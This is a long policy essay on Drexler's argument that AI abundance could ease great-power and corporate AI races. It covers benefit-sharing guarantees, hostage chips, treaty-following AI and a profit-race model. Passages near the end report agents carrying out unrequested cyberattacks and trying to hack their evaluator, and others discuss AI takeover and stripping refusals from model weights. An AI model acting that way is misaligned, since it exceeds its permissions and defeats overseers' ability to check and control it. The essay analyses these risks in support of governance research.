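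States could make similar promises to each other. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) describes three things they could share: resources for developing AI, access to finished systems, and money. A could cut off B's access to an online model within minutes or stop paying at the end of the year, but it couldn't take back technical knowledge. However, the benefits hardest to take back are also the most likely to make B a stronger competitor. The paper cites research suggesting that sharing technology could tempt a party that is behind into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

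They also warn that a country that had planned around promised benefits could be more vulnerable than before if the leader withdrew them. The record of voluntary transfers between countries is poor. Rich countries have long had a United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

Concern for its reputation would do little to restrain a state that no longer needed others' cooperation, and Patell and Guest point out that American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a rival if the voters gained from it. Making large sacrifices to show goodwill wouldn't solve the problem, because a government that plans to dominate its rivals has even more to gain than a peaceful one from being left alone until it is strong enough, so it would sacrifice at least as much. Even a government that made the promise sincerely could change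 its mind or lose office before it had to keep it.

### What the nuclear bargains delivered

Dennis and colleagues mention Atoms for Peace as a possible model for AI. Under this programme, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. The recipients got reactors and training, but some of the technology from that period also helped spread nuclear weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States.

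The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain. States without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return, the treaty recognised their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Most of the other states have kept their side, although North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The American and Russian stockpiles are now far below their Cold War peaks, but all five powers still have nuclear weapons. An AI treaty could easily end up as lopsided as this one, in which inspectors check what the weaker states do but nobody can compel the stronger ones to disarm.

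Ukraine's experience is a more direct warning to a party that falls behind. When the Soviet Union broke up, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine. Ukraine agreed in 1994 to send them to Russia in exchange for fuel for Ukrainian nuclear power stations. The two countries completed this part of the deal by 1996, and each could see what the other was delivering along the way.

The remaining promises had no such check. In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek action by the UN Security Council, where each of them has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons. The document did not oblige them to defend Ukraine with their own forces. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

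A laggard that dismantled its AI programme in return for a future share would be in a similar position to Ukraine when it gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory. It would lose its bargaining power first and then have to rely on the leader's word. The comparison is imperfect, because Russia had kept control of the launch codes and nobody can be sure that the warheads would have protected Ukraine. It would be safer for the laggard to pause its programme in stages, keep the ability to restart it, and receive something of lasting value at each stage.

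### Owning part of the winner

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) suggests letting rivals buy shares in the companies that might build AGI. Foreign citizens and governments, including China's, could invest, perhaps with a cap of 20% per country. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell. Bostrom thinks that property law may be more reliable than a new institution, and that wealthy and influential people would defend the arrangement to protect their own money.

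Shareholding could greatly reduce the gap between winning and losing. Suppose A and B each own 20% of the other's AI industry, and the winner's industry earns 900 units while the loser's earns 100. The winner ends up with 740 units (80% of 900 plus 20% of 100) and the loser with 260. On the logarithmic scale, this cuts the gap from 2.2 to about 1.05.

But A's courts control the register that records B's shares. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves after the 2022 invasion, and a crisis over AI could lead to a similar freeze. Bostrom also concedes that the United States might refuse to sell its best AI systems abroad. China could then receive dividends but still fall behind militarily, so he thinks shares alone wouldn't make it abandon its own projects today, though it might pursue them less urgently. He can imagine rivals stepping back and relying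 on the shared project if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing carried an extreme risk of catastrophe.

Alaska's oil fund is an example of what law can and can't protect. In 1976 Alaskans amended their constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's income from oil royalties and leases into a permanent fund. Politicians can't spend the principal without another amendment. Since 1982 almost every resident has received a yearly dividend from the fund, but the constitution doesn't protect those payments. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half when oil revenue fell, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut in 2017.

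The dividend survives largely because the people who receive it can vote. Citizens of a leading AI country might be able to defend a similar fund as long as elections mattered, but a rival country would have no vote there. Bostrom's proposal to give influential Americans and foreigners the same kind of shares would give B some allies inside A, though A could still confiscate the foreign shares and leave the American ones alone.

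### Assets held hostage

A could instead deposit something valuable with a third party, and lose it if it broke its promise. But A would have to hand over the deposit before it became rich. Even if A pledged everything it owns today, the deposit would be worth half a unit, while breaking the promise later would gain it 100 units. Patell and Guest suggest that the deposit could grow with the economy or consist of things that stay scarce, such as treasured historical artefacts.

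They consider AI chips more promising. A could keep many of its chips indefinitely in a country it doesn't control, because it could use them remotely. If A attacked B or stopped paying, that country could seize or destroy the chips.

Suppose A has logarithmic utility, its output falls in proportion to the computing power it loses, and it takes everything if it breaks its promise. The table shows roughly how much of its computing power A would have to keep abroad so that it would not gain by breaking its promise.

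| Share promised to B | Host is certain to act | 50% chance that it acts | 20% chance that it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 10% | 10% | 19% | 41% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% | 97% |

Computing power held abroad as a hostage can therefore secure a small share much more easily than an equal one. A 10% share looks achievable if the host is reliable, but an equal share would require a great power to put three-quarters of its computing power in foreign hands, which none is likely to do.

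Finding a reliable host would be hard. The United States would prefer a friendly country, which China might not trust to act against American interests. A host could also use the chips to extort money from A. If A had a decisive lead, it might capture the chips by force, although it would have to attack the host and B at almost the same time. B would also need to know that A wasn't building more data centres at home, since these would reduce the proportion of its chips that A stood to lose.

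Bostrom describes a variation in which several countries hold cryptographic keys to American data centres. Each country would regularly send a signed message, and the data centres would shut down if too few messages arrived. The threshold could be set, for example, so that any two-thirds of the countries could shut down the data centres but no single country could. This would work only until A built data centres without this shutdown mechanism.

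All these arrangements work only while A needs something it doesn't fully control. They are stronger than a pledge because others can act without A's consent, but they would fail if A's lead let it replace that asset or take back control of it. They could still give B time to catch up.

### Building it together

If rivals built advanced AI in a joint project, a decisive lead would belong to the project rather than to any one of them. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposes creating such a project by treaty, with a mechanism for distributing the benefits equitably among its members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* takes as its model Intelsat, an intergovernmental consortium that built a global network of communications satellites. Intelsat's members voted largely in proportion to how much they invested in the system and used it.

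At first the United States dominated Intelsat, a joint satellite communications project, but it gradually lost some of its power to other members, so a leading country has accepted a smaller role in a joint technology project before. But satellite telephone calls didn't threaten anyone's survival, and the Soviet Union stayed out and set up a rival network, Intersputnik, with other socialist countries. If the main rival to a joint AI project also set up its own instead of joining, whichever side fell behind would still have no guarantee of a share.

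Membership protects B only if B has some control over what the project does. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to build superintelligence might quickly be able to disarm every other military power, and would then decide for itself whether to hand power back. If A hosts the data centres and employs most of the engineers, it could seize the project at that point. B would be safer if the system couldn't run without B's consent. But this veto would also let B block urgent safety work or demand better terms, so A would have good reasons to resist it.

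### Machines that refuse to break promises

A newer idea is to build the agreement into the AI systems that A could otherwise use to break it. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. If such agents ran A's treasury and armed forces, they would keep paying B its 100 units and refuse orders to attack B. To check that the agents would comply, *Law-Following AI 3* suggests having a neutral third party, bound by confidentiality, inspect both sides' agents.

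B would have to be confident that the agents it knew about were faithful and that A wasn't hiding other powerful ones. Patell and Guest consider both very hard to verify. Developers can't yet make AI systems refuse forbidden requests reliably, and anyone with a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can cheaply remove its trained refusals. A faithful system might also help design an unfaithful successor.

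Another option is to put the rules in the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) distinguishes agreements in which modified chips only prove compliance from those in which the chips also enforce common rules. If the chips only prove compliance, other states have to punish cheating by retaliating, perhaps by ceasing to comply themselves. That threat would do little to deter a state with a decisive lead. Rules enforced by the chips wouldn't depend on retaliation, but A could escape them by secretly making unmodified chips.

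*Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay, imagines rivals giving AI systems control of weapons so that the systems can enforce a settlement. The two sides' AIs might inspect each other's weights or jointly train a successor. The essay acknowledges that weights don't reveal how a model will behave and that one side could subtly sabotage the training. But it argues that the checks needn't be perfect, because the deal only has to be better than the alternative.

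In principle, this guarantee could hold even in a race that A was about to win, because the enforcer would hold the decisive force instead of A or B. But A and B would have to set up the enforcer before A took the lead, and a mistake in its rules could be permanent. If the leaders who signed the deal had bad aims, the enforcer would protect those aims too.

The ability to make binding commitments can also cause conflict. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives the example of two AIs that each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource before learning that the other has done the same. Neither successor can then back down.

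### Would the powerful keep sharing?

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that advanced economies built welfare states partly to prevent socialist revolutions, after industrialisation had destroyed older ways of life. If AI and robots replaced both workers and soldiers, a country's elites would have no incentive to fund public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an unlikely but catastrophic possibility.

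Bostrom considers the reply that owners could share by giving up very little. If one slightly generous person ended up with 1,000 galaxies and gave away 0.1% of those resources, everyone alive could have ten solar systems. One such person would be enough even if most owners were selfish.

This is a good reason to expect that people would not starve in a world with many rich owners, as long as the others let a generous owner give. The reason is much weaker if a single person or government controls everything. It also does little for a rival state, which wants to be safe as well as rich and wouldn't want to live on charity. Bostrom himself doubts that people would find such distant generosity realistic enough to keep them from taking desperate measures beforehand, which is one reason he prefers shares that people can own now.

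### The promises so far

OpenAI once had something close to a windfall clause. It capped its investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit that controlled the company. In October 2025 it removed the cap and gave the nonprofit about a quarter of the shares instead. If OpenAI became enormously valuable, the nonprofit would receive much less than under the original promise. OpenAI changed the terms long before it had a decisive lead, when it needed to attract investors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows it to weigh the public good against profit, but Dennis and colleagues note that this status doesn't require it to give away profits above any threshold.

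Governments have promised even less. China lists shared benefits among the principles of its Global AI Governance Initiative, and in 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. In 2024 the United States announced a partnership that pledged $100 million to expand AI skills and access in developing countries, about 14 cents for each person in extreme poverty. Since 2025 US policy has been to promote exports of American AI, which gives buyers access but no share of the profits. None of these commitments entitles another country to a fixed share of the gains or gives it a way to collect one.

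## Does the argument apply to AI companies?

Drexler writes mainly about great powers, but companies build the most advanced AI systems. A company can fail without anyone dying, its owners can hold shares in its rivals, and a government can make it keep its contracts.

### Investors and their risks

Drexler's argument requires A to dislike gambling with its gains. An investor can own small parts of hundreds of companies, whereas a state can't spread its fortunes over many countries. Suppose an investor with logarithmic utility has 100 units of wealth, including 0.5 in company A. A can have 5 of 10 units for certain, or try for 9 and be left with 0.5 if it fails. A state in A's position would tolerate a 20% risk of failure. The investor would tolerate 46%, nearly as much as someone who valued every unit equally, because even complete success would add only 8.5% to her wealth.

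Abundance makes her more careful. With 1,000 units to divide, success would make her ten times richer, and she would tolerate a 22% risk. That is still almost three times the 8% in Drexler's model.

Owners also lose less than the public in a disaster, because the law generally limits shareholders' losses to what they invested. An accident that caused damage worth a thousand times the company's value would cost them no more than an ordinary bankruptcy. A large enough catastrophe could kill them, but it could also kill people who own no shares.

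Competition is a bigger problem for Drexler's argument. His laggard does well because a tenth of a vast total is still a lot, but a company that shares a market may earn almost nothing. Suppose customers value an AI service at 100 and it costs 10 to run. A single supplier could charge nearly 100 and earn nearly 90. Two equally good suppliers would undercut each other until the price was close to 10, and customers would get nearly all the benefit. If the value and the cost both rose a thousandfold, the single supplier would earn nearly 90,000, while the two rivals would still earn very little. The world would be much richer in either case, but each company would have far more reason to want the market to itself.

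Shared ownership works the other way, because an investor with equal stakes in A and B gets the same total whether they split 1,000 units evenly or 900 to 100. She has no reason to risk the expansion for A's sake. José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu reported in 2018 that American air fares were 3 to 7% higher because the same funds owned competing airlines, though other economists dispute this. Microsoft and Nvidia each own part of OpenAI and also agreed in 2025 to invest in Anthropic. But neither investor controls OpenAI or Anthropic, and Nvidia sells chips to both, so it may profit from the race itself.

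### When profit-seeking companies hold back

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each company chooses its speed of development at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. While the more capable company is past the threshold, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits.

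A company with capability *A*₁ and a rival with capability *A*₂ earns profit at the rate

e^(α*A*₁ − β*A*₂).

Alpha (α) is how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and beta (β) is how much its rival's progress lowers that profit. Alpha is larger than beta, so both companies' profits grow when they advance together. In the simplest version of the model, the risk of disaster is a constant rate λ whenever the leading company is beyond the threshold, and zero otherwise.

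If both companies race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but there is no risk. Racing adds (1 − *g*)(α − β) to growth and λ to risk. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), no agreement to keep pace can last, because either company can do better by racing, whatever the other does.

A second cutoff applies when the rival is certain to race. A company that is ahead and level with the safety threshold can slow to speed *g* and remove the danger for as long as it stays ahead. It loses (1 − *g*)α in profit growth, since its rival advances either way. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, the company does better by slowing, so permanent racing by both companies is no longer stable. When λ is between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both stable, as in an assurance game.

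For example, suppose safety advances half as fast as companies can, and full-speed progress raises a company's own profit at a rate of 30% a year and lowers its rival's at 20%. If both companies race, their profits each grow at 10% a year. The table compares this with a case in which a company's own progress raises its profit at 45% a year, so profits grow at 25% if both race.

| Stable outcome | Yearly risk if joint growth is 10% | Yearly risk if joint growth is 25% |
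|---|---|---|
| Racing only | below 5% | below 12.5% |
| Racing or pacing | 5% to 15% | 12.5% to 22.5% |
| Pacing only | above 15% | above 22.5% |

Fudenberg and Koh don't discuss abundance, but their formulas have two implications for it. The first is that making every profit a thousand times larger wouldn't change the cutoffs, because they depend only on growth rates and the speed of safety research.

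Second, faster joint growth makes restraint harder. Suppose the risk is 10% a year and investors discount future profits at 30% a year. With joint growth of 10%, keeping pace forever is worth 4 years of current profit and racing forever is worth 3.3, so both companies would prefer restraint. With joint growth of 25%, keeping pace is worth 5.7 and racing 6.7, so the companies race, although they would be richer than before either way. AI-driven abundance would probably reach companies as faster growth, so in this model it is more likely to prevent restraint than to encourage it.

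Fierce competition could offset this. If rivals passed nearly all their gains on to customers, beta would be close to alpha, and racing together would add almost nothing to profits. The lower cutoff would fall towards zero, and pacing could be stable at almost any level of risk, though racing could be stable too.

This model gives more reason for hope than Tan's, in which the disaster doesn't affect a company's decision because a rival will deploy its system anyway. In this model, the risk depends on the most capable company, so a leader can reduce the danger by slowing down. But it must let its rival catch up, after which both advance only as fast as safety research allows. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never slows, because it would give up too much growth by waiting and the existing systems would stay dangerous in the meantime. Faster safety research makes restraint easier,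 mainly by reducing how much growth a company gives up.

The argument also depends on the assumption that a disaster ends both companies' profits. This fits a catastrophe, or an accident that led governments to shut down the whole industry. But a smaller accident might send the careless company's customers to its rival, which would give the rival less reason to prevent it.

### What rivals can't see

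Companies often use better models internally than any they have released. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by assuming that a model becomes visible to the rival, and affects profit and risk, only after a delay. A company can then race in secret and build a lead before its rival responds. The threat that a rival will race in return deters both companies from racing at middling levels of risk, and a longer delay weakens that threat.

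In the example with 10% growth and a 10% yearly risk, the companies can sustain pacing only if the delay is less than about two and a half years. At a 6% risk, the limit is about five months. If the risk is below the lower cutoff, no amount of openness helps, and if it is above the upper cutoff, the companies can sustain pacing however long the delay is.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay. Placing them there would be easier than inspecting a rival state's military laboratories, since American companies are subject to the same courts and often hire from one another. But the evaluators would support restraint only if rivals learned enough from them to know when a company had begun to race.

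Other forms of cooperation could speed up the race. Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, points out that companies that pool data and computing power make their technology more valuable, so each may want to deploy it sooner. Kapelko proposes a body that would arrange such deals, charge for the extra danger and spend the money on safety research. The plan fails if that research also makes AI much more capable, as some safety research does.

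### Promises, profits and control

OpenAI's 2018 charter contains a promise that looks like a direct application of Drexler's idea. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI would judge whether a rival met these conditions, so it could always decide that none did. In September 2026, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) described Anthropic as winning the race, and OpenAI was still competing hard with it.

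The cap on OpenAI's investor returns was a better test because it affected money directly. From 2019, the first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, so someone who invested $10 million could get up to $1 billion. Once the company was worth enough to pay that, further growth would bring them nothing. An investor who would reach the cap if OpenAI won half the market therefore had no financial reason to risk anything to win 90% of it. Drexler expects abundance to have a similar effect by changing people's preferences rather than their contracts.

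OpenAI removed the cap on investors' returns in 2025. Sam Altman explained that the cap had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many AGI companies. OpenAI also needed enormous sums from investors, who could put their money elsewhere. They preferred uncapped shares, which is evidence that the prospect of a hundredfold return did not satisfy them, though they were choosing an investment rather than deciding whether to risk a catastrophe.

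Money may matter less to the people in charge. Altman told the US Senate in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. Emails released through Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders arguing about control in 2017. Musk wanted a majority of the shares and initial control of a planned for-profit company, though he said his control would soon be diluted. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI, and they also asked Altman why being chief executive mattered so much to him. These founders were worried about who would make decisions, and more wealth to share wouldn't have settled that. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg owns about an eighth of Meta but holds a majority of the votes.

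### The slowdown of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown across the industry.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Companies in democracies would then coordinate on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally governments would seek a global arrangement. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. Altman promised within a day that OpenAI would do the same, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. He also said that pacing had been a main topic of discussion within OpenAI in the preceding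 weeks. Musk also backed Amodei's call.

In November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said no incident had prompted it.

The effect on dangerous capabilities is probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones them by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because other research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks this estimate is slightly too low. He expects a larger effect from another Anthropic experiment, in which the company waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research. If the company did this throughout the period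 of rapid progress, it would postpone full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months.

Shared danger explains these steps better than shared gains. Amodei argues for slowing down because AI has begun to speed up its own development and because a group of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for (the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident). He fears that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He does expect abundance, but he presents it as a reason to build AI, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists AI's great benefits among his reasons for rejecting a pause. His reasoning fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which companies hold back once the risk is high enough, however large the prize.

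The incident also shows a weakness in their account of hidden models. OpenAI's agents tried to hack the system that was evaluating them, so a model can be dangerous well before a company releases it.

Companies also depend on staff who can leave, which gives employees some influence that citizens of a rival state lack. Amodei writes that when recruits tell other companies they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, those companies become more interested in that practice, which he calls a race to the top. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's effort to lead also pushes others to race towards superintelligence. Employees' influence may fade as AI does more of their work.

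### Is it legal to slow down together?

Courts can hold companies to their agreements, probably including a windfall clause. But they can also forbid a contract between competitors to improve their products more slowly, since it could break competition law.

Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver that would let competitors discuss safety. Altman said OpenAI wouldn't wait for one, and the company's policy chief said it had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), they allege an illegal agreement that the companies "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". The plaintiffs don't claim that the safety concerns are fake. The European Union offers no easy alternative,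 because it stopped granting individual exemptions of this kind in 2004.

The companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model need no contract, since each watches the other and responds. American law generally allows companies to behave alike without agreeing to, so silent restraint may be legally safer than open discussion. But silence makes it harder for companies to settle what counts as racing, and the lawsuit treats even public statements as an offer and an acceptance.

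Critics also suspect that the companies want to protect their position. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Karpf notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing needn't sacrifice commercial advantage. A leading company could sincerely fear a disaster and still prefer rules that kept it ahead. Its willingness to let a rival catch up, as the leader does in Fudenberg and Koh's model, would be a better test of its motives than its support for a delay that leaves its lead intact.

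If every American company sincerely chose restraint, they could use their lead over Chinese companies to work on safety, but a longer slowdown would require an agreement between governments. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Amodei also rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

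## Can the idea spread in time to matter?

The prospect of abundance can help governments agree on a longer slowdown only if they understand it in advance, as Drexler writes in the 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

### Plans for a crisis

In the 2018 talk, Drexler suggested focusing on plausible technologies that fall between what officials find credible and what engineering allows, and that raise the same policy questions. Officials won't discuss factories that work at the limits of physics, but they already worry about ordinary automation and jobs. This compromise weakens his argument only slightly, since most of the effect in his model comes with the first tenfold rise.

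Experts from rival states would then work out policies in unofficial talks, which diplomats call track two. Governments could file the results as contingency plans for events they consider unlikely. Drexler expects that "a hard shove from reality" would eventually discredit business as usual, and that leaders looking for alternatives would find draft agreements ready. He thinks fighting over resources in the South China Sea would look absurd by then. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* adds that the ideas can spread through analysts and advisers without any leader endorsing them first.

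This is a sensible way to prepare for a policy that nobody will adopt today. But leaders in a crisis will have other plans to choose from, and defence ministries employ far more people to plan for winning a conflict than for sharing the gains from AI.

### Pressing a rival to accept a good deal

Suppose A comes to believe in a cooperative outcome before B does. In *Coercive Cooperation*, Drexler names three things that could hold B back: it may not know that defensive stability is feasible, its institutions may exist to win conflicts, and it may fear that A will exploit any concession. He proposes that A use pressure to overcome these obstacles, not to extract concessions. Some officials in B's government would probably favour the same outcome, so A should avoid a public confrontation that would embarrass these allies.

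Drexler prefers warnings to threats, in Schelling's sense of the terms. "If you attack our homeland, we'll defend ourselves" is a warning. A promise to answer an attack on an ally with nuclear weapons is a threat, which an enemy may doubt because carrying it out would do so much harm to the country that made it. A would support its warnings about the arms race with open technical analysis, much of it done by AI. B might distrust A's AI systems, but Drexler thinks systems with different biases could check one another.

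The distinction is less clear in an arms race than in Schelling's examples, because A helps create the danger it warns about. B could reply that A should slow down first.

Drexler also suggests that if B understands mutual security and still refuses it, the refusal signals possible hostile intent, and A would arm faster. But a refusal may be only weak evidence of hostility. Suppose A thinks there is a 20% chance that B is hostile, that a hostile B would refuse 90% of the time, and that a peaceful but suspicious B would refuse 50% of the time. A refusal should then raise A's estimate only to about 31%. If A treated the refusal as proof of hostility, pressing B to cooperate could speed up the race.

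### Believing that the other side believes

Even if both governments accept Drexler's argument, they may still race. In the earlier example based on his payoffs, A had to be at least 74% sure that B would cooperate before cooperating itself. Suppose both are convinced that sharing is better, and A is 90% sure that B is convinced. But A also thinks that B is only 60% sure that A is convinced. Because 60% is below the 74% threshold, A expects B to race out of caution, so A races too.

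Drexler allows for this in his talk by calling for "everyone knowing that everyone else knows" that a change of direction would be good. Game theorists call this common knowledge. Two leaders who each read the same secret report don't have it, but a joint public statement can create it. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared together that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Each then knew that the other had said so publicly, but not whether he meant it.

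Drexler's methods are poorly suited to this last step. Unofficial talks work partly because participants can speak frankly in private, and contingency plans are easy to write partly because leaders can disown them. Both can spread a belief within each government while leaving the governments unsure whether the others share it. At some point leaders would have to commit publicly and make a sacrifice large enough to be convincing.

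### What Cold War experts achieved

*AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* mentions American and Soviet arms control as a source of lessons. The best-known unofficial talks of the Cold War were the Pugwash conferences, which began in 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides and elsewhere met in a Canadian village. The conferences shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of their founders.

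The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argued in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts influenced Soviet policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces. American scientists spent years telling Soviet colleagues that missile defences would drive both sides to build more missiles. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, rejected that argument when American officials put it to him in 1967, but in 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited such defences. Soviet leaders may also have signed because they feared that the United States would build a better system than theirs.

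This precedent supports Drexler's method but not his proposal. The scientists persuaded governments that large missile defences were dangerous, and Drexler would have to persuade those governments' successors that such defences would be safe with enough production and verification.

Gorbachev's change of course in the 1980s is closer to what Drexler hopes for. In 1982 an international commission led by the Swedish politician Olof Palme argued that rivals could be secure only together. One of its members, Georgy Arbatov, advised Soviet leaders. Western peace researchers, some of them at Pugwash workshops, were designing armies that could defend territory but not invade. Gorbachev took up both ideas. In December 1988 he announced that the Soviet Union would cut 500,000 troops and reorganise its forces in Eastern Europe for defence.

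Evangelista and Thomas Risse credit these networks with supplying the ideas. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth put more weight on the Soviet economy, which was falling behind and could no longer support the cost of the rivalry. Both accounts can be partly right, and together they match Drexler's picture of ideas prepared in advance and taken up in a crisis. However, this crisis came from scarcity, not from the expectation of plenty. It also took a new leader to act on the ideas, and his country broke up three years after the speech. Chinese leaders have studied that collapse as a warning, so the example may not appeal to them.

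The timing is also discouraging. Fifteen years passed between the first Pugwash conference and the treaty on missile defences, but the leading AI companies are only months apart in capability.

### Who sees the world as zero-sum?

Drexler's message would have to overcome zero-sum thinking, the common belief that some people's gains tend to come at others' expense. Chinoy, Nunn and colleagues (2026) surveyed about 20,400 US residents for *Zero-Sum Thinking and the Roots of US Political Differences*, asking whether they saw this pattern between citizens and noncitizens, trading countries, ethnic groups, and income classes. People who saw one of these relationships as zero-sum tended to see the others that way too. They were also more likely to support redistribution, affirmative action and tighter limits on immigration.

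Zero-sum thinking was weaker among people whose families had risen economically over the generations and stronger among those with enslaved ancestors. In a separate check on 72 countries, it was also weaker among people who had experienced faster economic growth in their first 20 years, after accounting for when and where they were born.

These are associations, but they suggest that abundance can change how people think about other people's gains. The respondents had lived through the growth, though, whereas Drexler needs leaders to respond to growth they have only heard about. Chinoy and colleagues also note that zero-sum thinking may persist after the conditions that produced it have gone. Xi Jinping, born in 1953, spent his first 20 years in a China that went through famine and the Cultural Revolution. Donald Trump grew up during America's postwar boom, but Rendall and colleagues quote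 him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

A leader who thinks this way may be right. If advanced AI would give one country a decisive advantage, that part of the contest is zero-sum, and information about wealth shouldn't change the leader's mind.

### Talking about a race

Researchers have worried for years that describing AI as a race could help create one. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, separated the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric partly reflected real changes, such as China's announced goals for leadership in AI, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage collaboration. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) similarly argued that people who see AI as an arms race misjudge its risks and add new ones.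 It opens with Vladimir Putin's 2017 claim that the leading nation in AI would rule the world.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgment that the story of a US-China race for dominance began as a fiction, and that almost everyone promoting its stronger forms is in the West. Some of them stand to gain from investment or lighter regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes how American politicians use the race to argue against rules for AI, and cites Senator Ted Cruz's advice to beat China through innovation instead of "European-style regulations".

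This evidence shows that race talk is useful to people who want to move fast. It is weaker evidence that the talk makes them move faster, since they might have found another argument.

### Could the message backfire?

Drexler wants to tell rulers that AI could multiply their resources a thousandfold, but a ruler might conclude that she must develop advanced AI first. Rendall and colleagues cite his essay for the hope that scarcity might largely stop causing conflict. They also warn that the mere possibility of taking over the world through superintelligence could set off an arms race.

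Much depends on what else the ruler believes. Suppose, for example, that A has half a unit and logarithmic utility. Entering the race uses up 0.4 units and gives A an even chance of winning all the growth. If A stays out, it keeps its half unit but gets none of the growth unless B offers a deal.

| What A's ruler believes | Value of racing | Value of the alternative | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources will grow by half, and there is no deal | −1.41 | −0.69 | Stay out |
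| Resources will grow a thousandfold, and there is no deal | 2.30 | −0.69 | Race |
| The same, but half of all victories would end in ruin | 0.00 | −0.69 | Race |
| Resources will grow a thousandfold, and a reliable deal offers A 100 units | 2.30 | 4.61 | Accept the deal |

News of abundance leads a ruler who would have stayed out to race. The usual reply is to warn that the gain could also be lost, which doesn't always prevent this. *Framework for a Hypercapable World* gives such a warning by setting the shared interest in the expansion against the danger of forfeiting it. With no deal available in the third row, where ruin leaves A no worse off than defeat, A still races unless it thinks at least 65% of victories would end in ruin.

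The warning makes A more willing to accept a deal that might not hold. Assume that a broken deal would leave A with its original half unit. If A sees no danger in racing, it needs to think the deal has at least a 57% chance of holding. If it expects half of all victories to end in ruin, a 13% chance is enough. The message is therefore safest when it includes the gain, the danger and a way to share.

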